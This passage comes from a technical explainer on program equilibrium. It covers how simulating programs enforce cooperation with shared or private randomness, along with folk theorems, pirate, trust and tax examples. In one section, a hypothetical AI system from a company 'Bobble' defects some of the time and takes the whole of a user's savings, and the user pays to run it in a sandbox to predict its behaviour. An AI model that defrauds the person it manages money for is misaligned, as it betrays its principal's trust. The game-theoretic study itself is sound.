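Only the last pair of actions determines the payoffs. The deepest simulation starts last and finishes first, so it corresponds to round 1 of a repeated game. Kovarik and colleagues prove that, for any number of players, this game is equivalent to the repeated game in expected payoffs, and they derive the same folk theorem with the same strict minimax condition.

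Suppose the chance of refusal is 1% and an agent has just watched seven nested simulations. The probability that the agent is real is 1%, and it would be the same after seventy. Philosophers disagree about how to assign probabilities when someone might face the same situation several times without remembering it, as in the Sleeping Beauty problem, but most of the proposed methods agree here because only one pair of agents in the chain can have watched exactly seven simulations. Similarly, a player who reaches any given round of the corresponding repeated game has a 1% chance of being in the last one.

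Cooper and colleagues describe their correlated bots as, very roughly, a decentralised version of this device. The central version is simpler in that it doesn't need screening. Even if an agent randomises privately in a simulation, everyone sees the same result on the same screen, so their histories still agree.

But the players have to trust whoever runs the device. Kovarik and colleagues give the example of Alice and Bob, who would each donate more to a charity if the other did too. They authorise a third person, Cecile, to donate up to $100,000 for each of them. Each submits a program that receives the results of the nested simulations and outputs an amount. Cecile runs the procedure and donates the amounts that the programs output at the top level. The programs receive only numbers, so they can't detect whether they are being simulated. If they had to send the money from their owners'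 bank accounts, Cecile would need a convincing copy of each bank's online system. Kovarik and colleagues suggest that cryptography might eventually replace Cecile by letting the players run the simulation jointly, with nobody learning anything if one of them cheats.

A limit on the number of simulations causes the same problem as a finite seed, and a lower limit makes it worse. Suppose the device continues with probability 0.8 each time but never runs more than three nested simulations. The real agents then watch three simulations 51% of the time, and any agent who has watched three knows that it is real. This knowledge makes cooperation unravel in the prisoner's dilemma. In some other games, agents can sustain cooperation over a fixed number of rounds, so a limited device could still be useful for those.

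The bad equilibria of the folk theorem exist here as well. For example, one agent could use grim trigger to enforce a deal in which it defects and the other cooperates whenever the number of nested simulations is divisible by ten. With a 1% chance of refusal and the usual payoffs, the agent demanding this deal would average about 3.10 and the other about 2.69. Kovarik and colleagues expect joint simulation to improve outcomes in practice, because players have to agree to use it and would refuse if they expected to do worse than in the ordinary game. This would rule out outcomes worse than mutual defection, but not the unequal deal, since 2.69 is still far better than the mutual defection payoff of 1.

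### Sharing secrets on condition

The designs so far assume that every player knows the payoffs. DiGiovanni and Clifton use shared randomness in games where players have private information and a lack of trust can prevent them from revealing it.

Their main example is a dispute between two countries over territory. For illustration, suppose the territory is worth 1 and a war would do 0.1 of damage to each side. Country 2 would win with probability 0.8 if its army is strong and 0.2 if it is weak, so it expects 0.7 from a war if strong and 0.1 if weak. Country 1 thinks a strong and a weak army are equally likely, and offers country 2 a share of the territory. An offer of 0.7 would always keep the peace and leave country 1 with 0.3. An offer of 0.1 would leave country 1 with 0.9 if country 2 is weak, but lead to a war worth 0.1 to country 1 if country 2 is strong, for an average of 0.5. Country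 1 therefore makes the low offer, and half the time there is a war.

If country 2 is strong, it could let in inspectors to prove it. But the inspectors would also find the weak point in its defences, and country 1 could then profit from a sneak attack. If country 2 would lose more from the attack than it could gain from a better offer, it keeps the inspectors out and fights.

A program can make disclosure conditional. For example, country 2's program could reveal everything only if country 1's program will respond to a strong army by offering 0.8 and not attacking. Country 2 would then get 0.8 instead of 0.7, and country 1 would get 0.2 instead of 0.1.

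DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for such arrangements. Each player must expect at least as much as they could secure under punishment, whatever their private information. The punishers share their information with each other but withhold it from the player they are punishing. The proof uses abstract commitment devices that recognise each other by identity, so they punish any other device, even one that would behave the same way.

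To avoid this fragility, DiGiovanni and Clifton also built a version that uses simulation. As Cooper and colleagues summarise it for ordinary program games, the program plays its part in the agreed outcome with probability ε, determined by the shared random device. Otherwise, it simulates each opponent once. If they all play their parts, it does too, and if one of them deviates, it plays the minimax strategy against that player. This produces an approximate equilibrium, in which a player might gain by deviating, but only slightly.

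Because these programs return probabilities, a worker's program that stole a third of the time would have to return "steal with probability 1/3", and the employer's program would detect this immediately. Correlated ε-grounded π-bots observe only single actions, so they might need many rounds to detect the same behavior. But they can use the whole record, which lets them follow strategies that forgive a deviation after a few rounds or punish some deviations more than others, while DiGiovanni and Clifton's program can only play its part or punish.

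## What can be enforced with private randomness only

Players don't always have a source of random numbers they all trust. Without one, they can use uncorrelated ε-grounded π-bots, which still halt but run every player's program on their own private lists of random numbers.

Each player's real program therefore simulates a different repeated game. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld calls the back and forth in these simulations "complete fiction" when the players have no shared randomness. He imagines two players who want to deter a third, Alice. The first player's simulation might show both of them punishing Alice for defecting, while the second's shows everyone cooperating. In the real game, the first player then punishes Alice and the second cooperates, which happened in neither simulation.

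Whether one player detects a deviation is now independent of whether the other does. It is also independent of whether Alice deviates in the real game, because her real program uses a list that neither of them has seen.

Private lists remove the need for screening. Every program has to read its private list to find its time step, so a rule against reading it would punish everyone. The bots record actions, so a program that reads a spare random number and then cooperates counts as a cooperator. Cooper and colleagues add that if a bot always plays the same action in equilibrium, any other program certain to play that action against the bots can replace it without changing anyone's payoff.

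### Three pirates with separate lists

With private lists, the three pirates can't enforce equal sharing (10 gold pieces each) for any ε, whereas with a shared list they could for any ε up to 1/5. Cooper and colleagues prove this with a program that defects if the number after the one that sets its time step is below 3/4. This is the same program that didn't help pirate 1 when the list was shared.

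Every simulation in a run uses a list that still contains both numbers. All the simulated copies of pirate 1's program therefore read the same number, so pirate 1 defects in every simulated round or in none. The table shows one possible game with ε = 0.1. Pirates 2 and 3 submit bots that cooperate unless they find a deviation, in which case they hire a lawyer.

| | List begins | Time step | Pirate 1 in the simulated rounds | Real action |
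|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pirate 1 | 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04, **0.40** | 3 | (not needed) | Defects |
| Pirate 2 | 0.27, 0.05, **0.93** | 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Pirate 3 | 0.71, 0.44, 0.08, **0.12** | 2 | Defects in both rounds | Hires a lawyer |

The bold number determines what pirate 1's program does throughout that run. In pirate 3's simulation, pirate 2 also hires a lawyer in round 2. But the real pirate 2 has seen only cooperation and doesn't hire one, so pirate 3's lawyer acts alone and has no effect. Pirate 1 gets 14 and the others get nothing.

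To find pirate 1's average payoff, suppose ε is so small that the other two pirates almost always have at least one round to look at. Each then detects a defection with probability 3/4, independently of the other and of pirate 1's real action.

- With probability 9/16, both hire lawyers and pirate 1 gets 9.
- With probability 7/16, at most one does. Pirate 1 then gets 14 with probability 3/4 and 10 with probability 1/4, which averages 13.

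The overall average is 10.75, more than the 10 that pirate 1 would get by cooperating.

Pirates 2 and 3 could punish by defecting instead. A single defection leaves a cooperating pirate 1 with nothing, so the two no longer have to act together. But this doesn't hurt pirate 1 when it really defects, because it then gets 14 whatever they do. Pirate 1 gets 14 with probability 3/4. It gets 10 if it cooperates and neither of the others defects, which has probability 1/4 × 1/16. Its expected payoff is 10 21/32, or about 10.66.

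The table gives pirate 1's average payoff for other probabilities of defecting, again for very small ε.

| Probability that pirate 1 defects | Others punish with lawyers | Others punish by defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 10.88 | 7.72 |
| 1/2 | 11.25 | 8.25 |
| 3/4 | 10.75 | 10.66 |
| 1 | 9 | 14 |

Neither lawyers nor defecting in return deters a pirate who defects three quarters of the time. Lawyers work against constant defection but already fail against a pirate who defects half the time, while defecting in return only deters occasional defections. Cooper and colleagues show that mixing the two punishments doesn't help, because pirate 1 then gets at least a weighted average of the payoffs under each. Pirates 2 and 3 also can't punish on suspicion when the record shows only cooperation, because an honest pirate would produce the same record and punishing it would end equal sharing.

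Raising ε hurts the honest pirates because they more often have no record to look at. At ε = 0.1, pirate 1's program averages about 11.18 against lawyers, but it would average only 9.63 if the pirates shared a list.

### Why long records don't catch the deviator

A long record can make up for the separate lists when an opponent makes a fresh random choice in each round, because even occasional defections are likely to appear in it. If such a program defects with probability 1/10 and ε is 0.01, another player's record contains at least one defection about 91% of the time.

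Pirate 1's method prevents this by making one random choice for the whole run. If its program defects with probability 1/10 in this way, each of the others finds a defection only 9.9% of the time, however long their records are. In general, a player can deviate with probability *q* in a way that each opponent detects with probability (1 − ε)*q*.

A deviator can't lower the detection rate any further. The latest round in an opponent's record comes from running the deviator's program on a list as random as the one it receives in the real game, so that round contains a deviation with probability *q*. The opponent has such a round with probability 1 − ε.

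So each opponent can be made to punish about as often as the deviator deviates, but no more often and not necessarily in the same games. Whether this is enough depends on how much the punishment relies on timing.

### Which payoffs the bots can hold in equilibrium

Cooper and colleagues turn this reasoning into two conditions. Suppose the players agree on strategies *s*₁, ..., *s*ₙ with average payoffs *v*₁, ..., *v*ₙ. These payoffs must be feasible without correlation, which rules out 1.5 each in the game where two players try to match on *a* or *b*.

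Now suppose player *i* deviates with probability *q*, and plays some other strategy *d* when it does. Each other player *j* has a rule *S*ⱼ that gives a punishment for every deviant action it might find. Write *S*ⱼ(*d*) for the mixture of punishments that *d* produces. If ε is very small, player *i*'s average payoff is

*W*ᵢ = *u*ᵢ( (1 − *q*)*s*ᵢ + *q* *d*, and (1 − *q*)*s*ⱼ + *q* *S*ⱼ(*d*) for every other player *j* ),

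where all the players randomise independently. The deviator switches to *d* with probability *q*, and each of the others switches to punishment with the same probability.

The necessary condition is that for every player *i*,

*v*ᵢ ≥ min over *S* ( max over *q* and *d* of *W*ᵢ ).

In words, the other players must have punishment rules under which player *i* can't gain from any deviation at any frequency. They have to fix these rules in advance, because they can't infer *q* from a record. If pirate 2 sees pirate 1 defect in every round, the record looks the same whether pirate 1 defects in 10% of games or in all of them.

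If *q* could only be 1, the condition would just require each player to get at least the minimax payoff, as Tennenholtz's theorem does. With private lists, the same punishments must also work for every smaller *q*. Equal sharing among the pirates meets the minimax requirement, but no single punishment works for every *q*.

The sufficient condition is slightly stronger. For some λ greater than zero, every player *i* must satisfy

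*v*ᵢ ≥ min over *S* ( max over *q* and *d* of ( *W*ᵢ + λ*q* ) ).

Any deviation must now cost the deviator at least λ*q*, an amount proportional to how often it happens. If this holds, some equilibrium of uncorrelated ε-grounded π-bots produces the payoffs. (Cooper and colleagues print the slack term as −λ*q* in both versions of the paper, but their proof needs +λ*q*. With a minus sign, a large enough λ would let every feasible payoff qualify, including equal sharing among the pirates.)

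The bots need this margin because ε is never zero. Opponents detect a deviation with probability (1 − ε)*q* instead of *q*, which gives the deviator a small advantage.

Another small error arises when the agreed strategies are random. If a player has agreed to cooperate half the time, a single defection in the record doesn't show that the player deviated. The proof therefore uses fixed schedules, like the one in the folk theorem for shared lists, so that any departure is visible. A deviator can choose which parts of the schedule to depart from, but gains little from this when ε is small. Both errors are at most proportional to *q*, so a loss of λ*q* outweighs them once ε is small enough.

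### A quick test using rare deviations

Checking the necessary condition requires searching over all punishment rules and deviations. Cooper and colleagues derive a simpler test from it that can rule out many outcomes with a few subtractions.

When *q* is small, two players rarely depart from the agreement in the same game, since the probability of that is only about *q*². The deviator's average gain therefore comes almost entirely from games in which exactly one player departs from it. To apply the test, add up these changes in player *i*'s payoff:

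- the change when player *i* deviates and everyone else keeps to the agreement;
- for each other player, the change when that player alone imposes the harshest punishment and everyone else, including player *i*, keeps to the agreement.

If the total is positive for some deviation, uncorrelated ε-grounded π-bots can't enforce the outcome.

The game between the employer and the worker fails this test. The worker gains 7 by stealing from a trusting employer and loses 1 by being watched while honest. The total is +6, so the employer can't keep the worker honest. With a shared list, grim trigger could keep the worker honest for any ε up to 1/8.

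The employer's longer memory doesn't help here. Suppose the employer's program follows grim trigger and the worker's program makes one random choice for the whole run, stealing in every round with probability 1/3. At ε = 0.05, the worker averages about 4.07, the same as a thief could get against the two-player π-bot, which remembers only one action. The employer often watches when the real worker is honest and trusts when the real worker steals.

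Passing the test doesn't guarantee an equilibrium. In the pirates' game, pirate 1 gains 4 pieces by defecting alone, but loses all 10 by cooperating when either of the others defects. The total is 4 − 10 − 10 = −16, so the pirates pass easily. Their agreement fails only because pirate 1 can also defect often. In the interview, Oesterheld says low-probability deviations are usually the more problematic case, because the other players are so unlikely to detect them at the same time.

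### Games in which timing doesn't matter

Watching is an effective punishment only if it coincides with a theft, because it then lowers the worker's payoff by 10 instead of 1. In other games, a punishment lowers the punished player's payoff by the same amount whatever that player is doing, so it doesn't matter that the punishers act in the wrong runs of the game.

A game is additively separable if each player's payoff is a sum of terms, each of which depends on only one player's action. The prisoner's dilemma introduced at the start is an example, since each player gets 1 for defecting plus 3 if the other player cooperates. Average payoffs in such a game depend only on how often each player takes each action, not on which actions occur together.

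Private lists don't affect those frequencies. Each real program runs everyone on a single list, just as it would if the list were shared, and its action doesn't depend on whether the other real programs have the same list. Its action therefore has the same distribution as that player's last move in the repeated game. In most games the payoffs can still differ, because the programs' actions are no longer correlated in the same way. In an additively separable game this correlation doesn't affect average payoffs, so a player's average payoff is again ε times the expected total payoff in the repeated game.

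Cooper and colleagues use this to prove a folk theorem. In an additively separable game with any number of players, uncorrelated ε-grounded π-bots can sustain in equilibrium any payoffs that are feasible without correlation and give every player strictly more than their minimax payoff. Correlation wouldn't make any more payoffs feasible in these games, because expected payoffs depend only on how often each player chooses each action. Lacking a shared list therefore doesn't reduce the set of payoffs the players can enforce.

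The theorem covers the payoff-transfer game, in which players 2 and 3 can each defect and player 1 can move money from one to the other. Programs that could run only one simulation each had no way to keep everyone cooperating in this game. The uncorrelated ε-grounded π-bots can use these policies:

- Player 1 cooperates if nobody has defected in the record, and otherwise takes 3 from whoever defected first.
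- Players 2 and 3 cooperate if nobody has defected in the record, and otherwise defect.

Suppose player 2 switches to a program that defects with probability *q*. Each defection gains it 5. Player 1 and player 3 each detect the deviation with probability at least (1 − ε)*q*, and each then costs player 2 a further 3. Player 2's average gain is therefore at most

5*q* − 6*q*(1 − ε),

which is zero or negative if ε is at most 1/6. At ε = 0.1, a player 2 that always defects gets 5.6 instead of 6. The calculation for player 3 is the same, and player 1 has nothing to gain.

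The punishments often happen in the wrong games. If player 2 defects half the time and ε is 0.1, then in about 15% of games it defects and neither of the others punishes it, and in another 10% it cooperates and both punish it. These mistakes cancel out on average because each punishment lowers player 2's payoff by exactly 3, whether or not it has defected.

Filan wondered whether separate lists would also make it impossible to identify who defected first. Oesterheld doubted it. When player 1's program simulates player 3, the simulation uses player 1's list, even when the simulated player 3 runs player 2. So if player 3 defects in response to player 2, player 1's record also contains player 2's earlier defection.

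### A trust game with a receiver who mixes

The longer record also helps in some two-player games that aren't additively separable. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a sender who can keep 3 dollars or send them to a receiver, in which case they double to 6. A charitable receiver then returns 4 and keeps 2, while a greedy one returns 2 and keeps 4. The table lists the sender's payoff first.

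| | Receiver is charitable | Receiver is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Sender sends** | 4, 2 | 2, 4 |
| **Sender keeps** | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |

In a natural compromise, the sender always sends and the receiver is charitable about half the time, so each averages about 3. The receiver's program can do this by being charitable in odd-numbered rounds and greedy in even-numbered ones. At ε = 0.1, it is charitable about 53% of the time. The sender then averages 3.05, slightly more than it would get by keeping the money, and the receiver averages 2.95.

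The sender's program has to allow the scheduled greed and punish the rest. It keeps the money if the latest round in its record is odd-numbered and the receiver was greedy in it, and otherwise it sends. Suppose the receiver's program is also greedy in some odd-numbered rounds, which raises its overall probability of being greedy by *d*. For small ε, it averages about 3 + 2*d* when the sender sends, but the sender now keeps the money with probability of about *d*. The receiver's average payoff is about

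(1 − *d*)(3 + 2*d*) = 3 − *d* − 2*d*²,

which is below 3 for any positive *d*. A receiver that is always greedy has *d* = 1/2 and gets about 2.

Oesterheld's two-player π-bot can't enforce this compromise. It receives one simulated action without its round number, so it can't distinguish scheduled greed from extra greed. If the sender's bot sometimes keeps the money after seeing greed, it will also do so when the receiver is following the agreement, so the sender no longer always sends. If the bot never keeps the money after seeing greed, the receiver does best by always being greedy, which leaves the sender with 2.

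Better terms for the sender show where the two equilibrium conditions come apart. Suppose the sender wants the receiver always to be charitable, so that the payoffs are 4 and 2. A receiver that is greedy with probability *q*, using one random choice for the whole run, would average

(1 − *q*)(2 + 2*q*) = 2 − 2*q*²

if the sender detected it with probability *q*. The receiver never gains, so full charity meets the necessary condition. But its loss is proportional to *q*² and not to *q*, which is too little for the sufficient condition. The sender in fact detects the greed with probability (1 − ε)*q*, and the receiver's average becomes

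2 + 2ε*q* − 2(1 − ε)*q*².

For any positive ε, this is above 2 when *q* is small enough. At ε = 0.1, a receiver that is greedy 5% of the time gains about half a cent per game, so full charity is not an equilibrium.

The sender can come close by letting the receiver be greedy occasionally. If the agreement allows greed a tenth of the time, the payoffs are 3.8 and 2.2. The receiver now has more to lose when the sender keeps the money, and fewer charitable rounds in which to cheat. When ε is very small, being greedy with extra probability *q* lowers the receiver's payoff by at least 0.4*q*. This meets the sufficient condition, so the bots can enforce the agreement with a small enough ε.

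## What no simulating program can enforce without shared randomness

Uncorrelated ε-grounded π-bots can't enforce equal sharing among the three pirates, partly because the bots use a single private list for each run. A designer could instead write a program that uses fresh lists, takes several samples or follows another rule for when to stop. Cooper and colleagues define a class that contains all such programs to find out what any of them could achieve.

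A program is simulationist if it uses the other players' programs only by running them. It can run them with any list of random numbers and against any programs, as long as each of those is either a submitted program or itself simulationist. CooperateBot and DefectBot qualify because they don't use the other programs at all, and the ε-grounded bots qualify too. CliqueBot doesn't, because it compares the programs' texts.

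### Why the definition refers to itself

Without the restriction on which programs a simulated program can face, a program could learn about its opponent's source code without reading it. Suppose player 1's program runs player 2's program against a probe that cooperates if its opponent's code contains a double space and defects otherwise. If player 2 submitted an ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.05, the bot cooperates outright 5% of the time and otherwise runs the probe on its own source code and copies the result. It therefore always cooperates if its code contains a double space, and cooperates only 5% of the time if it doesn't. Player 1's program could distinguish the two cases after a few runs. The definition excludes player 1's program because the probe isn't simulationist.

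With three players, two of the programs can together check whether the third exactly matches a stored text. Player 1's program runs player 2's program, giving it a text-comparing program as its first opponent and player 3's program as its second. Player 2's program, which stores the text, runs the first opponent on the second opponent and that text, then returns the result to player 1's program. The pair could therefore punish player 3 for adding a single space.

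In the interview, Filan suggested a similar recursion, in which one simple program is the base case and other programs count as impartial based on how they act towards impartial programs. Oesterheld replied that the definition of simulationist programs is partly meant to address this issue. Two CliqueBots that differ by one space act alike towards simulationist programs, since both defect against all of them.

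### Taking two samples instead of one

Some simulationist programs can enforce outcomes that ε-grounded ones can't. Cooper and colleagues show this with a harsher version of the trust game. A fair receiver returns 4 of the 6 dollars and keeps 2, but a greedy one now keeps all 6.

| | Receiver is fair | Receiver is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Sender sends** | 4, 2 | 0, 6 |
| **Sender keeps** | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |

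Uncorrelated ε-grounded π-bots can't enforce the outcome in which the sender sends the money and the receiver is fair, because it fails the quick test for rare deviations. The receiver gains 4 by being greedy when the sender sends and loses only 2 when the sender wrongly keeps the money, for a net gain of 2.

Two much simpler programs can do this. The receiver submits a program that is always fair and runs no other program. The sender's program splits its list into the odd and even entries, runs the receiver's program once on each half, and sends the money only if both runs are fair.

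To see why the second run matters, suppose the receiver switches to a program that is greedy with probability *q*. It averages 2 + 4*q* whenever the sender sends. If the sender's program took only one sample, it would send with probability 1 − *q*, and the receiver's average payoff would be

(1 − *q*)(2 + 4*q*) = 2 + 2*q* − 4*q*².

This is above 2 for any *q* between 0 and 1/2, so a little cheating pays. With two samples, the sender sends with probability (1 − *q*)², and the receiver averages

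(1 − *q*)²(2 + 4*q*) = 2 − 6*q*² + 4*q*³,

which is below 2 for every positive *q*.

| Probability of greed | Receiver's payoff, one sample | Receiver's payoff, two samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 2.16 | 1.94 |
| 0.25 | 2.25 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Because the two halves of the list are independent, the receiver's program can't arrange to be fair in both samples whenever it is fair in one. Two samples therefore detect rare greed almost twice as often as one does. This is just enough here, because the receiver gains twice as much from greed as it loses from a mistaken punishment. The worker gains 7 by stealing and loses 1 by being watched, so the employer's program needs more samples. If the worker's program runs nothing, honesty is the best response to an employer's program that takes seven independent samples and watches if any of them shows a theft. With six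 samples, the worker would still gain slightly from occasional theft.

This method works easily only because one side doesn't simulate. If the receiver submitted a program that played fair with probability 0.1 and otherwise simulated the sender, the calls would multiply as they do with three players, and the sender's program would halt only about 1% of the time.

### When simulation has a price

The sender in this game also simulates for free. If each run cost a cent, the sender would do better to submit a program that always sends, and the receiver would then do better to be greedy. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study this problem in games where only one player can simulate the other.

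In the main example, Alice is deciding whether to let an AI system from a company called Bobble manage her savings of $100,000. If the system cooperates, it makes a $50,000 profit, which she and Bobble split. If it defects, Bobble takes the whole $150,000. Alice would ordinarily decline, but she can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the system in a sandbox and find out exactly what it will do.

Alice can't simulate every time. If she did, Bobble would always cooperate, and she could save the $7,000 by trusting blindly. In the equilibrium with simulation, Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and trusts blindly otherwise, while Bobble defects 7% of the time. Defecting earns Bobble $150,000 one time in six, which averages $25,000, the same as cooperating. Simulating saves Alice $100,000 in 7% of cases, which averages $7,000, the same as it costs. On average Alice makes $16,250 and Bobble makes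 $25,000, while both would get nothing if she walked away.

A lower price doesn't make Alice simulate more often. At $2,000, she still simulates with probability 5/6, because that probability keeps Bobble indifferent. Bobble, however, defects only 2% of the time.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation helps in a broad class of trust games. In these games, both players would do better than in every ordinary equilibrium if the simulated player could commit to an action first. Except in games with certain ties in the payoffs, simulation adds an equilibrium that both players prefer to all the ordinary ones, as long as simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount. Outside this class, simulation can do harm. In a zero-sum game, it can only help the simulator. If two business partners keep their profits behind a password, and one can simulate the other at little loss,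 that partner could discover the password, so the other would refuse to join the business. Working out whether simulation helps in an arbitrary game is computationally hard (co-NP-hard), but the equilibria are easy to find when the simulator loses little by simulating and payoffs are drawn at random.

### Learning the probabilities but not the action

Alice's programmer could predict even the random choices of Bobble's system. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) instead assumes that simulation reveals only the probabilities of the simulated player's actions. This limit can entirely remove the benefit of simulation.

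In their version, Bob sends a robot to deal with Alice. If she trusts it, they each earn $20,000 when it cooperates, and it takes $100,000 from her when it defects. Alice breaks even by trusting a robot that cooperates with probability 5/6. She has already paid for the simulation when she sees the results, so she will trust any robot that cooperates at least that often. Bob therefore has no reason to submit a more reliable one. As a result, Alice never earns back the cost of simulating, and the only equilibrium is the original one, in which she walks away.

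Kovařík and colleagues prove that this kind of simulation never adds an equilibrium that is better for both players when the simulated player sees the simulator's action before moving. Trust games have this order of moves, since Bob's robot acts after Alice has handed over the money. The theorem assumes that the simulated player never picks a response when another would be better for both players.

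Simulation becomes useful again if Alice can trust the robot partially without the robot detecting it. Suppose partial trust earns each of them $10,000 if the robot cooperates and limits a theft to $25,000. Alice switches from full to partial trust when the robot's probability of cooperating falls below 15/17, or about 88%. Bob earns more under full trust, so he lowers the probability only to that level. If simulation costs $2,000, Bob submits the 88% robot 92% of the time and a robot that always defects otherwise. Alice simulates about 31% of the time and otherwise trusts partially. She averages about $3,400 and Bob about $17,200.

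The paper proves similar positive results for a wider class of games with degrees of trust, and for games in which the players also have to coordinate. Learning only the probabilities of another player's actions can be better than predicting the actions exactly, because a randomly chosen password, for example, stays secret.

In the sender and receiver game, by contrast, a simulation on a fresh list shows one action drawn from the opponent's probabilities, but not the probabilities themselves or the opponent's real action. Kovařík and colleagues leave games with several such samples to future work. More samples wouldn't be enough to protect a sender who simply chose the best response to them. A sender who learned *q* exactly would still send whenever *q* was at most 1/4, so the receiver could be greedy a quarter of the time and leave the sender with an average of 3. The sender's program prevents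 this by committing in advance to keep the money after any greedy sample, even when sending would earn more on average.

### Why every simulating program has a time step

Taking more samples doesn't remove every obstacle, because any chain of simulations that halts has a last run, which simulates nothing. A simulationist program's time step, for a given list of random numbers, is the length of the longest chain of simulations it starts. A program that runs no simulations has a time step of 0. For a group of ε-grounded bots with the same ε, this is the same number as before.

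Cooper and colleagues prove that a simulationist program can respond only to deviations at time steps earlier than its own. Suppose player 1 replaces its program with one that first runs the original and measures how deep the simulations go. The new program returns the original's action if the time step is below 5 and deviates otherwise.

The longest chain that player 2's program starts at time step 5 has length 5, so every copy of player 1's program in that chain has a time step of 4 or less. Those copies all act as the original would. Player 2's program can get information about player 1's only by running it, so it would need a time step of at least 6 to detect the replacement.

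If player 1 deviates at every time step from *t* onwards, the probability that it deviates is the probability that its own time step is at least *t*. With private lists, player 2 responds only if its own time step is at least *t* + 1, which is independent of whether player 1 deviates.

In every equilibrium of simulationist programs, therefore, some distribution of time steps and some choice of punishments must make deviations of this kind unprofitable for every player and every starting point *t*. No simulationist program can enforce an outcome that fails this test. An outcome that passes may still be unenforceable, because the test assumes that each player can observe the exact probabilities of everyone's actions at all earlier time steps, as if from unlimited samples.

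### Why programs may not punish by looping forever

The theorem needs one more condition, because Cooper and colleagues compare only programs that halt against each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose player 1's program simulates the opponent, defects if the opponent cooperates, and loops forever if the opponent defects. If player 2 submits CooperateBot, both programs halt, and player 1 gets 4 while player 2 gets 0. Player 2 would like to switch to DefectBot, but player 1's program would then never halt, so DefectBot doesn't count as an alternative. Without the extra condition, the two programs would technically be an equilibrium, even though player 2 gets less than the minimax payoff of 1.

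Cooper and colleagues therefore require programs to halt "output independently", meaning that the submitted programs halt against each other with probability 1 and still do so if one player switches to any program that halts whenever the original did. The looping program fails this requirement because it no longer halts when DefectBot replaces CooperateBot. The ε-grounded bots meet it because their random lists, not the simulations' results, determine which simulations they run.

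### The pirates again

To show that no simulationist programs can enforce equal sharing (10 gold pieces each) with private lists, we assume that some do and compare the time steps of pirates 1 and 2.

1. Let *t* be the highest time step that pirate 1 reaches or exceeds with probability at least 3/4. Pirate 1 switches to a program that defects at time step *t* and all later ones.
2. The others can't deter this by defecting. Even if they both defected in every game, pirate 1 would get 14 at least three quarters of the time, for an average of at least 10.5.
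3. They must therefore use lawyers, which work only if both hire one. Suppose pirate 3 always detects the deviation. If pirate 1 defects with probability *p* and pirate 2 detects it with probability *q*, pirate 1's average gain is 4*p*(1 − *q*) − *q*. This is zero or negative only if *q* is at least 4*p*/(4*p* + 1). Since *p* is at least 3/4, so is *q*. Pirate 2 must therefore reach time step *t* + 1 with probability at least 3/4.
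4. Now let pirate 2 be the one who deviates, from time step *t* + 1 onwards. By the same reasoning, pirate 1 must reach time step *t* + 2 with probability at least 3/4. But *t* was the highest time step for which that was true.

Mixing the two punishments doesn't help here either, because each pirate has to be a step ahead of the other with probability 3/4, and no pair of time steps can satisfy that at every level.

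For example, suppose all three pirates stop with probability 0.1 at each level. Pirate 1 reaches time step 2 with probability 0.81 and time step 3 with probability 0.729, so it defects from time step 2 onwards. Pirate 2 would have to detect this with probability at least 0.764, but it reaches time step 3 with probability only 0.729. If pirates 2 and 3 hire lawyers whenever they detect the deviation, pirate 1 gets about 10.99 on average.

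Pirate 1's earlier method made one random choice for a whole run, which a program could expose by taking independent samples. Deviating by time step works however the other programs arrange their lists, but the proof depends on the payoffs. The probability must be above 5/7 to make defection an ineffective punishment and at most 3/4 for the last two steps to work. If a lone defector got 13 instead of 14, no probability would satisfy both conditions and this argument would fail.

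Simulationist programs with only private lists can't enforce equal sharing, however many samples they take. Tennenholtz's text-comparing programs can enforce it without shared randomness, so simulationist programs with only private lists can't match the full folk theorem.

### The unsettled two-player case

The proof about the pirates needs a third player. With two players, the limit may be much less severe. Cooper and colleagues prove that a two-player outcome passes their test if it gives both players strictly more than their minimax payoffs and is efficient in a strong sense:

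- Any other pair of strategies would make at least one player strictly worse off.
- If each player deviated only rarely, so that the two deviations almost never coincided, at least one player would still lose on average.

Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma meets these conditions. If player 1 defects with probability *p*, it gains *p*, but it loses 3 each time player 2 defects in response. Player 2 therefore needs to detect the deviation with probability only *p*/3. To deter player 2 from deviating that often, player 1 needs a detection probability of *p*/9. The required probability keeps shrinking in this way, so the players can choose time steps that meet every requirement. For the pirates, the required probability stays at 3/4. The proof for two players shows that in any outcome meeting the conditions, the required probability shrinks each time it returns to the same player.

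It is an open question whether simulationist programs can enforce every such outcome. The test assumes that players observe exact probabilities, but real programs have only samples. Cooper and colleagues sketch a program that might come close. It splits its list into several independent lists and changes the first number in each to set the simulated program's time step. The simulations halt as long as that time step is always lower than the program's own.

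The program takes many samples at low time steps and only one at each higher time step. A deviation confined to high time steps is rare, so the hope is that the other player can deter it with the action that most hurts a player who is keeping to the agreement. The program also checks whether an unexpected action was the correct response to someone else's deviation, so that it doesn't punish a player for punishing that deviation. Cooper and colleagues conjecture that programs like this can enforce any equilibrium of a game in which players see a limited number of such samples. The size of the gap between that game and the one in their theorem is unknown.

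### Stopping at different rates

An ε-grounded bot has the same chance of stopping at every level, so its time step follows a geometric distribution. A designer could choose a different distribution for each player. For example, the fair receiver is always at time step 0 and its sender is always at time step 1.

An example with a government and 99 citizens shows that the choice of distribution can matter. The government chooses between liberal democracy and dictatorship, and each citizen pays or evades taxes. The table gives the government's payoffs.

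| | Everyone pays | Some evade | Everyone evades |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Democracy** | 0 | −10 | −100 |
| **Dictatorship** | 1 | 1 | −100 |

In a democracy, a citizen gets 0 for paying taxes and 1 for evading them. In a dictatorship, a citizen gets −0.1 for paying and −10 for evading. The players want to sustain a democracy in which everyone pays.

Geometric time steps can't achieve this because whichever side stops less often at each level is ahead throughout. The government must be well ahead at high time steps, and the citizens must be ahead at low ones. The government needs its lead because dictatorship lowers an honest citizen's payoff by only 0.1, so to deter a citizen who rarely evades, it has to detect evasion at least ten times as often as it happens. The citizens need theirs because only a revolt by all 99 of them deters a government that is usually a dictatorship. If each citizen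 detected the dictatorship independently with probability 0.93, all of them would do so in fewer than one game in a thousand.

Cooper and colleagues give other distributions that pass the test:

| Time step | Government | Each citizen |
|---|---|---|
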